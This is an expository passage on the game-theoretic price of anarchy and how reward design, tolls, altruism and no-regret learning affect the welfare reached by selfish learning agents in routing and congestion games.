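# The price of anarchy as a link between selfish learning agents and maximal social welfare

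## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory that compares the worst outcome a group can settle on when each member looks only after its own interest with the best outcome it could reach if somebody coordinated it. A price of 1 means that self-interest does the group no harm, and a price of 2 means that the group can lose twice as much as it had to. Computer scientists introduced the ratio in 1999 with internet traffic in mind. Others have since used it to study road tolls, energy grids and, more recently, groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error.

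### Two agents, two links

A game consists of some agents, a set of strategies for each agent, and a rule that assigns every agent a loss for each joint choice of strategies. A loss is whatever the agent tries to minimize, such as minutes of travel or money paid. The total loss is the sum of everyone's losses. Economists more often work with social welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards, where a reward is a negative loss. Maximizing welfare is therefore the same as minimizing total loss.

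*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999), the paper that started the subject, gives the smallest useful example. Two agents each send one unit of traffic between the same two points, and each picks one of two identical links. An agent's delay equals the total traffic on its link, so each agent's delay is 1 if they pick different links and 2 if they pick the same one.

The social optimum is the joint choice with the lowest total loss, and here it is to use different links, for a total of 2. That choice is also a Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no agent can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone: an agent that moved would only join the other one and lose 2. But the game has another equilibrium, in which both agents toss a coin. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be on either link, both links cost 1.5 on average, so neither agent gains by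 dropping the coin. The total loss is now 3 on average. The price of anarchy takes the worst equilibrium:

price of anarchy = (total loss at the worst equilibrium) / (total loss at the social optimum) = 3/2

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the group's performance by the traffic on the busier link. That traffic averages 1.5 when the agents choose by coin toss, compared with 1 at the optimum, so their ratio is also 1.5. They proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 1.5, however many agents there are and however much traffic each one sends. With links of different speeds, it can reach about 1.618, the golden ratio.

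Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou were motivated by the internet, where users and providers act without an authority that steers them towards, say, the lowest total delay. Computer science already had one ratio for what an algorithm loses by having limited computing time and another for what it loses by not knowing the future. The new ratio was meant to measure the loss from a lack of coordination. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the *best* equilibrium, which suits a designer who hopes to steer agents there. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the damage when nobody steers the agents.

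Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou originally called it the "coordination ratio". The present name came later, as Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* on the subject notes, and was in common use by 2004. The abstract of the journal version of *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) is nearly identical to the 1999 abstract, but adds the term "the price of anarchy".

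### Four drivers and a free road

In the two-link game, the inefficiency comes from unlucky coin flips. A road network with four drivers gives a more disturbing result, because no chance is involved. Each driver makes the choice that is individually best, and all four end up worse off.

The drivers travel from a start S to an end E, and each can go through A or through B. The roads S–A and B–E are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. The roads A–E and S–B are wide and take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the third on the other narrow road and need 30 + 45 = 75 minutes, so this split is an equilibrium. It is also the social optimum, with a total travel time of 260 minutes.

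Now a free road opens from A to B, taking no time at all. A driver can use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Suppose the drivers discover this one after another, coming alternately from the two old routes:

| Drivers on the shortcut | Latest switcher's time, before and after | Total loss of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 260 |
| 1 | 65 → 50 | 265 |
| 2 | 75 → 60 | 270 |
| 3 | 75 → 70 | 295 |
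| 4 | 85 → 80 | 320 |

Every switch helps the driver who makes it but raises the total travel time. The first driver to switch saves 15 minutes but adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already on road B–E. In the end, all four drivers need 80 minutes each, and none can save time by switching back, because a lone driver on a wide road would need 85.

This equilibrium is the only one. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, with all four drivers on it, and the wide road it replaces always takes 45. The shortcut is therefore at least 5 minutes faster than either old route whatever the other drivers do, which makes it a strictly dominant strategy. The social optimum is still a total of 260 minutes, with the new road empty, because the table gives the lowest possible total for each number of shortcut users and 260 is the smallest of these. The price of anarchy is therefore 320/260,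 or 80/65, about 1.23. Before the road opened, it was 70/65, about 1.08. In the worst equilibrium then, every driver tossed a coin to choose between the two routes, which took 70 minutes on average because the drivers sometimes crowded onto the same one.

The effect is named after Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) tests learning agents on a four-driver network with the same 65- and 80-minute commutes. It also cites a real case in the opposite direction, in which New York's mayor closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to ease congestion.

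### Agents that learn

A Nash equilibrium is a resting point, and its definition leaves open how anyone gets there. Learning agents start somewhere else and adjust.

Agents most commonly adjust their strategies by gradient descent on their own loss. An agent whose strategy is a number or a list of numbers calculates how its loss would change if it changed its strategy slightly while everyone else's stayed fixed, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the Braess network, the numbers are the probabilities that a driver takes each route. The shortcut is always the quickest route, so each step shifts probability towards it. Gemp and colleagues started drivers from random strategies, and gradient descent took them to the 80-minute equilibrium.

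A second game from the same work shows how far this can go wrong. Two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and their losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)  and  f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ),

where κ is a small positive constant. Think of x as effort. An agent's own effort costs it a little, and its neighbour's effort spares it a lot. Gradient descent sees only the part of the loss that the agent's own number affects, the square, and so pushes both numbers to 0. Take κ = 0.1. At the social optimum both numbers are about 0.95 and each agent loses 1.9. Let the agents start there and take ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1: each now loses about 9.1, and the loss climbs towards 10, the value at the only Nash equilibrium. No joint choice in this game has a higher total loss. The ratio is 10/1.9, about 5.3, and it grows without limit as κ shrinks. (Gemp and colleagues give it as 1/κ, which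 leaves out the optimum's own loss of 2 − κ.)

Gemp and colleagues conclude that the game, not short-sighted learning, causes the bad equilibrium here. They point out that agents reach the same equilibrium even with "opponent-shaping" methods, in which an agent predicts how its own step will change the other agents' next steps and exploits that. These methods don't help because agent 1's number has no effect on the direction in which agent 2 moves, so agent 1 has no influence to exploit.

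Gradient descent is only one learning rule. To analyze many rules at once, theorists use regret, which is how much more an agent lost over time than it would have lost with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. In the two-link example, each agent might always move to the link that was empty in the last round. If both start on link 1, they both move to link 2, then both move back, and keep alternating. Over 100 rounds each agent loses 200. Had it stayed on link 1 throughout, it would have met the other agent only half the time and lost 150, so its regret is 50, or 0.5 per round. The total loss is 4 in every round, which is worse than at *any* equilibrium of the game, so a bound on the loss at equilibrium does not limit the loss of agents like these.

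A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round tends to zero whatever the others do. Learning rules that achieve this exist and take little computation. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard result that regret over T rounds need not grow faster than √T, so the average falls roughly as 1/√T. In the two-link example, the other agent always uses at least one of the links no more than half the time, so an agent that stayed on that link would lose at most 1.5 per round on average. A no-regret learner must do about as well in the long run. Two of them together therefore lose at most about 3 per round, so the ratio of 3/2 applies to them even if their play never settles down.

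In the Braess network, the same reasoning leads to a bad outcome. Every trip off the shortcut takes a driver at least 5 minutes longer than the shortcut would have, so a driver who keeps making such trips keeps accumulating regret. No-regret drivers therefore end up on the shortcut nearly all the time, and their trips take 80 minutes each. Regret compares a driver's trips only with fixed routes that driver could have taken, not with what would happen if everyone else avoided the shortcut too.

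The equilibrium concept that matches no-regret learning is the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is looser than Nash equilibrium. It is a distribution over joint choices from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Piliouras and colleagues trace the idea to Moulin and Vial in 1978. For example, a signal on the two links might send agent 1 to link 1 and agent 2 to link 2 half the time, and swap them the other half. Each agent loses 1, but would lose 1.5 on average if it ignored the signal and stuck to one link, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, which requires the agents to randomise independently. If all agents are no-regret learners, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Barakat (2025) explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on learning in games.

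Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so taking the worst case over the larger set cannot lower the price of anarchy. In both small games it stays the same. In larger games the comparison requires additional tools, usually a property called smoothness, which limits how much the agents' deviations can add to the total loss.

### The best equilibrium and the worst-off agent

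Many games have several equilibria, and the ratio can depend heavily on which one is used. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) named the optimistic version the price of stability, which is the total loss at the *best* equilibrium divided by the total loss at the social optimum.

The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily larger than the price of stability. In one of their examples, k agents want to connect the same two points. They can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all k agents use the expensive link, each pays k/k = 1. An agent that moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so no agent has a reason to move, and this is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore k. Sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal, so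 the price of stability is 1.

Sometimes even the best equilibrium is poor. In another of their examples, the agents can share a path that costs slightly more than 1, but agent number i also has a private path of cost 1/i. With ten agents on the shared path, each pays slightly more than 1/10, so agent 10 switches to its private path, which costs exactly 1/10. The remaining nine now pay slightly more than 1/9 each, so agent 9 leaves too. The others follow one by one until the group pays 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, for what could have cost about 1. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that, with n agents, the worst-case price of stability in cost-sharing games of this kind is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows only logarithmically with n.

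They argue that the price of stability fits settings where a protocol proposes a solution and users only decide whether to stick with it. Learning agents that start from random strategies without a proposed solution aren't guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium, so the price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium, is the usual measure for them. The Braess network has only one equilibrium, so both prices equal 80/65.

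Adding up the individual losses is also a choice. Gemp and colleagues define an egalitarian price of anarchy alongside the usual one. It divides the largest individual loss at the worst equilibrium by the smallest that the largest loss can be in any outcome. For the four drivers it is again 80/65, because within each outcome, all four have the same loss.

The original 1999 ratio was egalitarian in this sense, because the traffic on the busiest link is the delay of the worst-off agents. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's example with many links shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In it, m agents with one unit of traffic each choose among m links at random, which is an equilibrium. An agent shares its link with fewer than one other agent on average, so its expected delay is 2 − 1/m, and the expected total delay is always less than twice the optimum. But the expected load on the busiest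 link grows without limit, roughly as log m / log log m, while at the optimum every link carries 1. The worst-off agent changes from round to round, so a ratio built on each agent's average delay would not show this growth.

### Where zero is set

The price of anarchy has a weakness that none of these variants removes: it depends on where one starts counting.

Suppose the four drivers must first reach S by a bridge that takes 100 minutes to cross, whatever the traffic. This constant cancels out of every comparison between routes, and out of the gradient and the regret, so no choice changes. The equilibrium still has all four drivers on the shortcut, and the optimum still has two on each old route. Each driver still wastes 15 minutes, but the ratio falls from 80/65 to 180/165, or from about 1.23 to 1.09.

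Subtracting a constant from every driver's delay raises the ratio instead. If we count only the delay beyond the 20 minutes that a lone driver on the shortcut would need, the ratio is 60/45, about 1.33. If we count only the minutes beyond the first hour, it is 20/5 = 4. Gemp and colleagues state the general rule. If n agents have a total loss of a at the worst equilibrium and b at the optimum, adding c to each agent's loss changes the ratio from a/b to (a + nc)/(b + nc). The new ratio tends to 1 as c grows, and to infinity as c falls towards −b/n. Although their work is devoted to reducing the ratio, its appendix calls it a "somewhat arbitrary and non-robust choice".

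One repair is to measure savings from a meaningful reference point. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a shared access road as an example, proposes a reservation cost, the cost at which an agent would give up and stay at home. The ratio then compares savings against that cost. If each of the four drivers would give up at 120 minutes, the optimum saves each of them 55 minutes and the equilibrium saves 40, a ratio of 1.375. Adding the bridge in front raises the drivers' limit to 220 minutes but leaves the savings and the ratio unchanged. However, somebody has to supply the limit, which is hard to observe. A limit of 200 minutes instead of 120 gives a ratio of 1.125, so the ratio still depends partly on an arbitrary choice of limit.

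Units cause a related problem when agents' losses have no common scale. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a two-player game, stated in rewards, where multiplying one player's rewards by 3 leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. They propose multiplying the agents' gains together instead of adding them, so that a change in one agent's unit cancels out. This choice can change whether a toll looks harmful or helpful. In the earlier traffic paper's example with two travellers, introducing a toll raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when the savings are summed, but lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they are multiplied. Judged by the worst-off traveller, the toll makes no difference. When all drivers measure their losses in minutes, the sum is easy to defend, and only the choice of zero point is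 in doubt.

A change to the losses that leaves incentives unchanged can still matter for welfare, however. Piliouras and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each agent's losses in one differ from its losses in the other only by an amount that depends on what the *other* agents do. The simplest case is a constant difference, but the game of effort above gives a more serious one. The term 1/(x₂² + κ) in agent 1's loss depends only on agent 2, so deleting it and the matching term in agent 2's loss leaves a strategically equivalent game in which each agent i just minimises xᵢ². Gradient descent takes exactly the same steps in both games and ends at (0, 0). That point is the social optimum of the reduced game but, for small κ, the worst outcome of the original. The difference in total loss here is real harm that the agents do to each other, yet it does not affect the gradients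 they follow. This raises the question of when agents that follow only their own losses come near the social optimum.

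## Rewards designed so that selfish agents serve the group, from 1999

In the game of effort, each agent's effort helps only its neighbour, so agents that follow their own losses end up making no effort. The most direct remedy is to change the losses. Before any learning starts, an engineer who builds a fleet of robots or the routers of a network can set each machine's objective with the whole group in mind.

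Wolpert and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned this idea into a research programme called collective intelligence. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) considers a large system of reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The system has little or no central control, and a "world utility", which is social welfare in the terms used so far, rates each possible history of the whole system. The designer must choose a reward for each learner so that welfare rises when every learner pursues its own reward. Wolpert and Tumer had in mind satellites, planetary rovers and data networks. They point out that such a designer has more freedom than a regulator, because an antitrust authority has to attach penalties to desires that people already have, whereas with artificial agents "the entire 'psychology' of the individual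 agents is at our disposal".

### The wonderful life utility

If every agent's reward is the welfare of the whole group, no agent gains at the group's expense, but the agents learn badly because each one's reward includes noise from all the others. Suppose 100 agents each add an independent random amount to welfare, with a standard deviation of 1. For any one agent, the other 99 together shift welfare by about 10 in a typical round. If its own choice makes a difference of 1, it must average over about 100 rounds before the noise shrinks to the size of that effect.

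A good reward therefore needs two properties. Wolpert and Tumer call a system *factored* if a change by one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises welfare. They call a reward *learnable* to the extent that it depends on the agent's own actions more than on everyone else's. In general, no reward has both properties in full. For example, if two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂, which may be negative, and welfare is their product, agent 1 should raise x₁ when x₂ is positive and lower it when x₂ is negative. A reward that depends only on x₁ is fully learnable, but it will reward changes that lower welfare for one of the two signs of x₂.

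Their compromise is the *wonderful life utility*, which is what game theorists would call a marginal-contribution reward: the group's welfare with the agent present minus its welfare without the agent. Write W(s) for the welfare of the joint choice s, and W(s₋ᵢ) for the welfare when agent i's part is deleted. Agent i's reward is then

rᵢ(s) = W(s) − W(s₋ᵢ).

The name comes from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been had he never lived. The calculation is cruder than the film, because the designer removes the agent's part and leaves everyone else's behaviour exactly as it was, without asking how the others would have reacted. This makes the reward fairly easy to compute, since it takes only a record of what happened and a formula for welfare.

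The reward is factored, and the proof takes two lines. Let agent i alone change its strategy, so that the joint choice goes from s to t. Then

rᵢ(t) − rᵢ(s) = [W(t) − W(s₋ᵢ)] − [W(s) − W(s₋ᵢ)]
= W(t) − W(s).

The subtracted term cancels because agent i has no influence on it. Any other term outside the agent's influence would cancel in the same way, and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls any reward built this way a "difference utility". These rewards are all strategically equivalent to giving every agent the group's welfare, so they have the same equilibria, but they differ in how much noise they remove. In the example with 100 agents, the wonderful life utility removes all of it because the other agents' contributions appear in both terms.

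A potential game is one in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward (or loss) whenever that agent alone changes strategy. Here that function is welfare. If a joint choice maximizes welfare, no agent can raise welfare by moving alone, so no agent can raise its own reward either, and the choice is a Nash equilibrium. The price of stability is therefore 1. If the agents take turns and switch only when they gain, every switch raises welfare. With finitely many joint choices, the switching has to stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. Agents that all switch at once can still overshoot, like the two agents who keep jumping to the empty link.

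Gradient learners may move at the same time, provided their steps are small. The slope of each agent's reward in its own number is the slope of welfare in that number, so the agents' separate steps add up to one step uphill on welfare. In the game of effort, "absent" can mean zero effort. Subtracting the total loss without agent 1's effort from the total loss with it leaves agent 1 with the loss

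x₁² + 1/(x₁² + κ) − 1/κ.

Agent 1's reward now includes both the burden of its own effort and the benefit of that effort to its neighbour. From any starting effort above 0, gradient descent with small steps leads to the social optimum, √(1 − κ), which is about 0.95 for κ = 0.1.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011), which dates from about 2002, also tested the idea on simulated data networks. It compared learning routers with routers that always send packets along the path with the lowest current cost. On one network with a load of four packets, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under lowest-cost routing, another case of Braess's effect. With wonderful life rewards, the cost rose from 72.3 to 73.4. With a single packet in the network, both methods used the new link to cut the cost from about 55.5 to 31. Across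 all the experiments, the cost was up to 32% higher under lowest-cost routing.

The learners were at a disadvantage in these experiments because they had only rough estimates of costs, while the cheapest-path routers knew the load everywhere. But the learning rule was so simple that Wolpert and Tumer mixed in decisions calculated from full knowledge of the network, with the mixing parameter set to one half in the main comparisons. Without this help, the learners did about as well as cheapest-path routing on the network just described and worse on a larger one, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the reward design than for the learning method.

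### Why bad equilibria can remain

The two-line proof considers only one agent moving alone, so it does not rule out equilibria with low welfare. Suppose two robots can lift a small box worth 1 or a large box worth 10, and lifting either box takes both robots. If both are at the small box, welfare is 1. If one moves to the large box alone, neither can lift anything, and both welfare and the moving robot's reward fall to 0, so neither robot moves. The price of anarchy is 10, and raising the large box's value would raise it without limit.

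The robots' incentives are factored, meaning that each robot does best for itself by doing what is best for the group, given what the other is doing. They are still stuck, because only a joint move would help. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) describes a class of games where this happens on a larger scale, and the price of anarchy has no upper limit even though the rewards reflect marginal contributions. It becomes bounded if we count only outcomes that no group of agents could improve on for themselves by moving together. That condition rules out the robots staying at the small box, since both would gain by moving to the large one.

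The boxes have a special feature, which is that a robot is worth more when another robot is already there. Many tasks have the opposite feature. A second camera pointed at the same gate adds less than the first one did. Mathematicians call a welfare function with such diminishing returns *submodular*. Let each agent's strategy be a set of elements, such as places to watch, and let welfare f depend on all the elements that somebody has chosen. Then f is submodular if

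f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

whenever A is contained in B and the element e is not in B. An extra element adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it.

### Half the optimum, guaranteed

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, found that diminishing returns are almost enough to limit the damage. He defined a *valid utility game* by three conditions:

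1. Welfare is submodular.
2. Each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution to welfare.
3. The agents' rewards add up to no more than welfare.

If adding elements also never lowers welfare, every Nash equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

For the proof, let s be an equilibrium and o a social optimum, and write s ∪ o for the imaginary situation in which every agent uses its equilibrium strategy and its optimal strategy at once. Then

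W(o) ≤ W(s ∪ o)
≤ W(s) + Σᵢ [W(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − W(s₋ᵢ)]
≤ W(s) + Σᵢ rᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
≤ W(s) + Σᵢ rᵢ(s)
≤ 2 W(s).

The first line holds because adding elements never lowers welfare. The second follows from adding the agents' optimal strategies to s one at a time. By submodularity, each adds at most what it would have added to the smaller collection s₋ᵢ. The third line is condition 2, applied to an agent that has just switched to its optimal strategy. The fourth holds because, by the definition of equilibrium, the switch doesn't increase the agent's reward. The last is condition 3.

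*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes that marginal-contribution rewards meet the conditions. Condition 2 holds with equality. For condition 3, if the agents arrive one at a time, starting from a welfare of 0, the increases in welfare add up to W(s). By submodularity, each agent adds at least as much on arrival as it would if it came last, which is its reward, so the rewards cannot add up to more than welfare. The two robots violate condition 3 because each has a reward of 10 at the large box, for a total of 20, while welfare is only 10.

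An example with two cameras shows that the ratio can come close to the bound of 2. Camera 1 can watch a gate, worth 1.01, or a yard, worth 1. Camera 2 can watch the same gate or a cupboard, worth 0.01. Suppose camera 1 watches the gate and camera 2 watches the cupboard, for a welfare of 1.02. Welfare falls to 1.01 if camera 1 turns to the yard, or if camera 2 turns to the gate, which camera 1 already covers. Neither camera moves, but with camera 1 on the yard and camera 2 on the gate, welfare would be 2.01. The ratio is about 1.97, and it gets as close to 2 as one likes as the cupboard's value and the gate's extra value over the yard, both 0.01 here, shrink toward zero.

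A designer can do better by basing rewards on something other than marginal contributions. In covering games, welfare is the total value of everything that at least one agent covers, as with the cameras. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) credits Gairing with rewards for these games that guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, and with a proof that no rewards guarantee more. This corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.58. The 2021 paper extends the guarantee to 1 − c/e for a wider class of games, where c measures how quickly returns diminish. If returns don't diminish, c is 0 and the guarantee is the full optimum.

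Vetta's conditions also hold in some games that nobody designed. Competition among shops for locations is a standard example. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) shows that a model of competing generative AI tools meets the three conditions, which gives it a price of anarchy of 2.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

The same idea applies to traffic, where the losses are delays. Each driver should bear the whole increase in total delay that they cause, including the delay to other drivers. Economists have studied tolls that do this since the early 1900s and call them marginal-cost tolls.

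On a narrow road in the four-driver Braess network, each of n drivers needs 10n minutes. Without one of them, the other n − 1 would each need 10 minutes less, so the charge is 10(n − 1) minutes. A driver's loss on the road, including the charge, is 10n + 10(n − 1) = 20n − 10, which equals the driver's marginal contribution to total delay, 10n² − 10(n − 1)². The wide roads and the shortcut have no charge because drivers don't slow each other down there.

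| Starting point | Driver's time plus charge | After the best switch | Total travel time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four on the shortcut | 80 + 60 = 140 | 115, on an old route | 320 → 295 |
| Two on each old route | 65 + 10 = 75 | 80, on the shortcut | 260 → 265 |

With the charge, the all-shortcut outcome is no longer an equilibrium, since a driver who goes back to an old route lowers their charged loss by 25. The optimum is still an equilibrium, since switching away from it raises the driver's charged loss by 5. Each switch changes the total travel time by the same amount as the driver's charged loss, as the two-line proof requires. If every driver settles on a definite route, the optimum is the only equilibrium, because from any other arrangement some driver can lower the total by switching.

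However, an equilibrium remains in which drivers choose their routes at random. Each driver takes the shortcut with probability 1/6 and each old route with probability 5/12. Travel time plus the charge then averages 45 on a narrow road, the same as on a wide one, so no driver has a reason to change these probabilities. The total travel time averages about 278 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1.07 with the charge, compared with 1.23 without it.

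The ratio includes only travel time. Leaving out the charge is harmless for artificial agents, because it is just a number in their reward signal. Human drivers would have to pay it, but in this network they would still be better off, with a total of 75 minutes including the charge, compared with 80 minutes before.

### When the charge makes things worse

Marginal-cost tolls can make the worst case worse in *atomic congestion games*, a large class of games. In these games, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads of a route, and the delay on each resource depends on the number n of agents using it. "Atomic" means that every agent is a whole unit that other agents can notice. If delays are affine (an + b), the price of anarchy without tolls is at most 5/2, and some games reach that bound. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion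 Games* that marginal-cost tolls raise the worst case to 3.

A network with two drivers shows how this can happen. Each driver has a direct road to the destination. Each also has a detour made up of two roads that only they use, then the other driver's direct road. Every road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If both drivers go direct, each needs 1 minute, for a total of 2. If both take their detours, each needs 3 minutes, for a total of 6.

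Without tolls, a detour is never worth taking, because the direct road takes only 2 minutes even when the other driver is on it. The toll on a road with n drivers is n − 1 minutes. When both drivers are on their detours, one who returns to the direct road needs 2 minutes and pays a toll of 1, which makes 3, the same as staying on the detour. Neither has a reason to return, so taking both detours, for a total of 6 minutes, is now an equilibrium. Making the quiet roads a second faster would turn the tie into a strict preference. The toll deters a driver from saving a minute because the other driver would lose one. Paccagnan and colleagues establish the worst case of 3 with a two-driver network with the same totals, 2 and 6.

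The toll raises the price of anarchy here from 1 to 3. The best equilibrium is still optimal because the game's potential is the total loss, but drivers who consider others can get stuck in a worse equilibrium that selfish drivers would leave.

Paccagnan and colleagues then used linear programs to find the tolls with the lowest worst-case price of anarchy among those that use only local information. Such a toll depends on the road's delay function and, unless the toll is constant, on the number of drivers on that road. The table gives the highest possible price of anarchy under each kind of toll.

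| Delay on each road | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant toll | Best local toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Up to n² | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| Up to n³ | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 |

Even a constant toll does far better than the marginal-cost toll. On a road whose delay is an² + bn + c, a fixed charge of 3a gives the price of anarchy of 5.33 in the second row. Tolls designed with knowledge of the whole network reach 2 for affine delays, so the best local tolls are less than 1% worse. All these figures also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for no-regret learners in the long run. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how designing tolls to improve the worst equilibrium affects the better ones.

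Research on altruism arrived at the same figure of 3 by another road. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each agent a loss of (1 − α) times its own delay plus α times everyone's total delay, so that α = 0 is pure selfishness and α = 1 pure altruism. For affine congestion games in which all agents have the same α, they cite a tight bound by Caragiannis and co-authors:

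price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The price of anarchy is 5/2 for selfish agents and rises steadily to 3 for fully altruistic ones. The value of 3 matches the toll result because the two games have the same equilibria. A fully altruistic agent minimises the total loss, and a tolled agent minimises that loss minus a term it cannot affect.

Chen and colleagues also show that the price of stability in these games is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as altruism, α, rises from 0 to 1. Their explanation is that an altruist considers how a move affects many other agents, and so accepts more situations, both good and bad, as stable.

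The effect of altruism on the worst case depends on the game. When agents share the cost of what they build, the worst case grows without limit. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, there are two links, one cheap and one expensive. If several fully altruistic agents all use the expensive link, an agent that moves alone to the cheap one adds that link's cost to the group's total and saves nothing, since the others still need the expensive link. So nobody moves, however expensive the link is. In valid utility games, the bound stays at 2 regardless of altruism. When every agent picks a single resource from one common list, altruism helps. For equilibria in which agents don't randomize, the bound is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

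Much of the good reputation of marginal-cost tolls comes from a different model, in which traffic is a continuous flow and each driver is negligibly small. There, the tolled equilibrium is always optimal. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that something similar holds for discrete drivers if the network stays fixed while their number grows. Their worst case of 3 doesn't contradict this, because they let the network vary with the number of drivers.

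The guarantee for continuous flow also requires everyone to take part. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, mixed fully altruistic traffic, such as well-meaning self-driving cars, with selfish commuters, and compared the worst resulting congestion with the congestion if everyone were selfish. In the networks he studied, the possible harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it shrinks to zero as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. These are worst cases, and in other networks a minority of altruists reduces congestion. But a designer who controls the rewards of only some agents cannot assume that making them altruistic will shorten anyone's trip.

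## Welfare guarantees for agents that learn, from 2008

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's proof of their 3/2 bound and Vetta's proof of his bound of 2 both assume that agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so neither covers agents that are still moving toward one.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, doubted that agents would reach a Nash equilibrium. Finding one can be computationally intractable even for a central computer that knows the whole game, and real agents often know much less. A game may also have several equilibria, and the agents may prefer different ones. And in an equilibrium that involves chance, such as the one with coin tosses in the two-link game, an agent gains nothing by keeping to its part, which only serves to keep the opponent indifferent.

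Blum and colleagues therefore assumed less, namely that each agent ends up with low regret. Their *price of total anarchy* is the highest average loss that a group of no-regret learners can have over many rounds, divided by the loss at the social optimum. Agents at an equilibrium have no regret, so this price is never lower than the price of anarchy. In several kinds of game it turned out to be no higher either:

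| Game | What the ratio measures | At equilibrium | No-regret learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| k sellers choosing locations | Sales of the worst-off seller | (2k − 2)/k | (2k − 2)/k |
| Valid utility games | Welfare | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion games with affine delays | Total loss | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| Two identical links | Traffic on the busier link | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| n identical links | Traffic on the busiest link | About log n / log log n | At least about √n |

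Agents can have no regret without ever being at an equilibrium. Suppose three sellers set up souvenir stands every morning in a town where two squares get ten tourists each and a side street gets one. The sellers rotate through the three places, so each sells 7 souvenirs a day on average. A seller who instead stayed in one square would have it alone one day in three and share it on the other two, for an average of (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.7, so no seller has any regret. Yet each day the seller in the side street, who sells 1, could have sold 5 by joining someone in a square. Blum and colleagues used a similar rotation to show that no-regret play need not converge to an equilibrium. They also proved that a no-regret seller gets at least half of an equal share of the sales in the long run, even if the other sellers behave erratically or maliciously.

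The last row of the table is the exception, and another rotation explains it. Suppose 100 agents share 100 links. In each round, ten agents crowd onto one link and the other 90 each have a link to themselves. The agents take turns being in the crowd, and the links take turns holding it. An agent is in the crowd a tenth of the time, so its average delay is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If it stayed on any fixed link, it would meet 0.99 other agents on average and have an average delay of 1.99, so again nobody has any regret. The total delay is 190, less than twice the optimum of 100, but the busiest link carries 10 agents in every round, compared with 1 at the optimum and about 4 when all the agents choose at random. The no-regret condition limits each agent's average delay, and the crowd adds little to that average because its members keep changing.

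### Smooth games

Blum and colleagues proved their results game by game. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, which he first presented in 2009, found the pattern that many such proofs share. Write Cᵢ(s) for agent i's loss under the joint choice s, and C(s) for the total loss. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two joint choices s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

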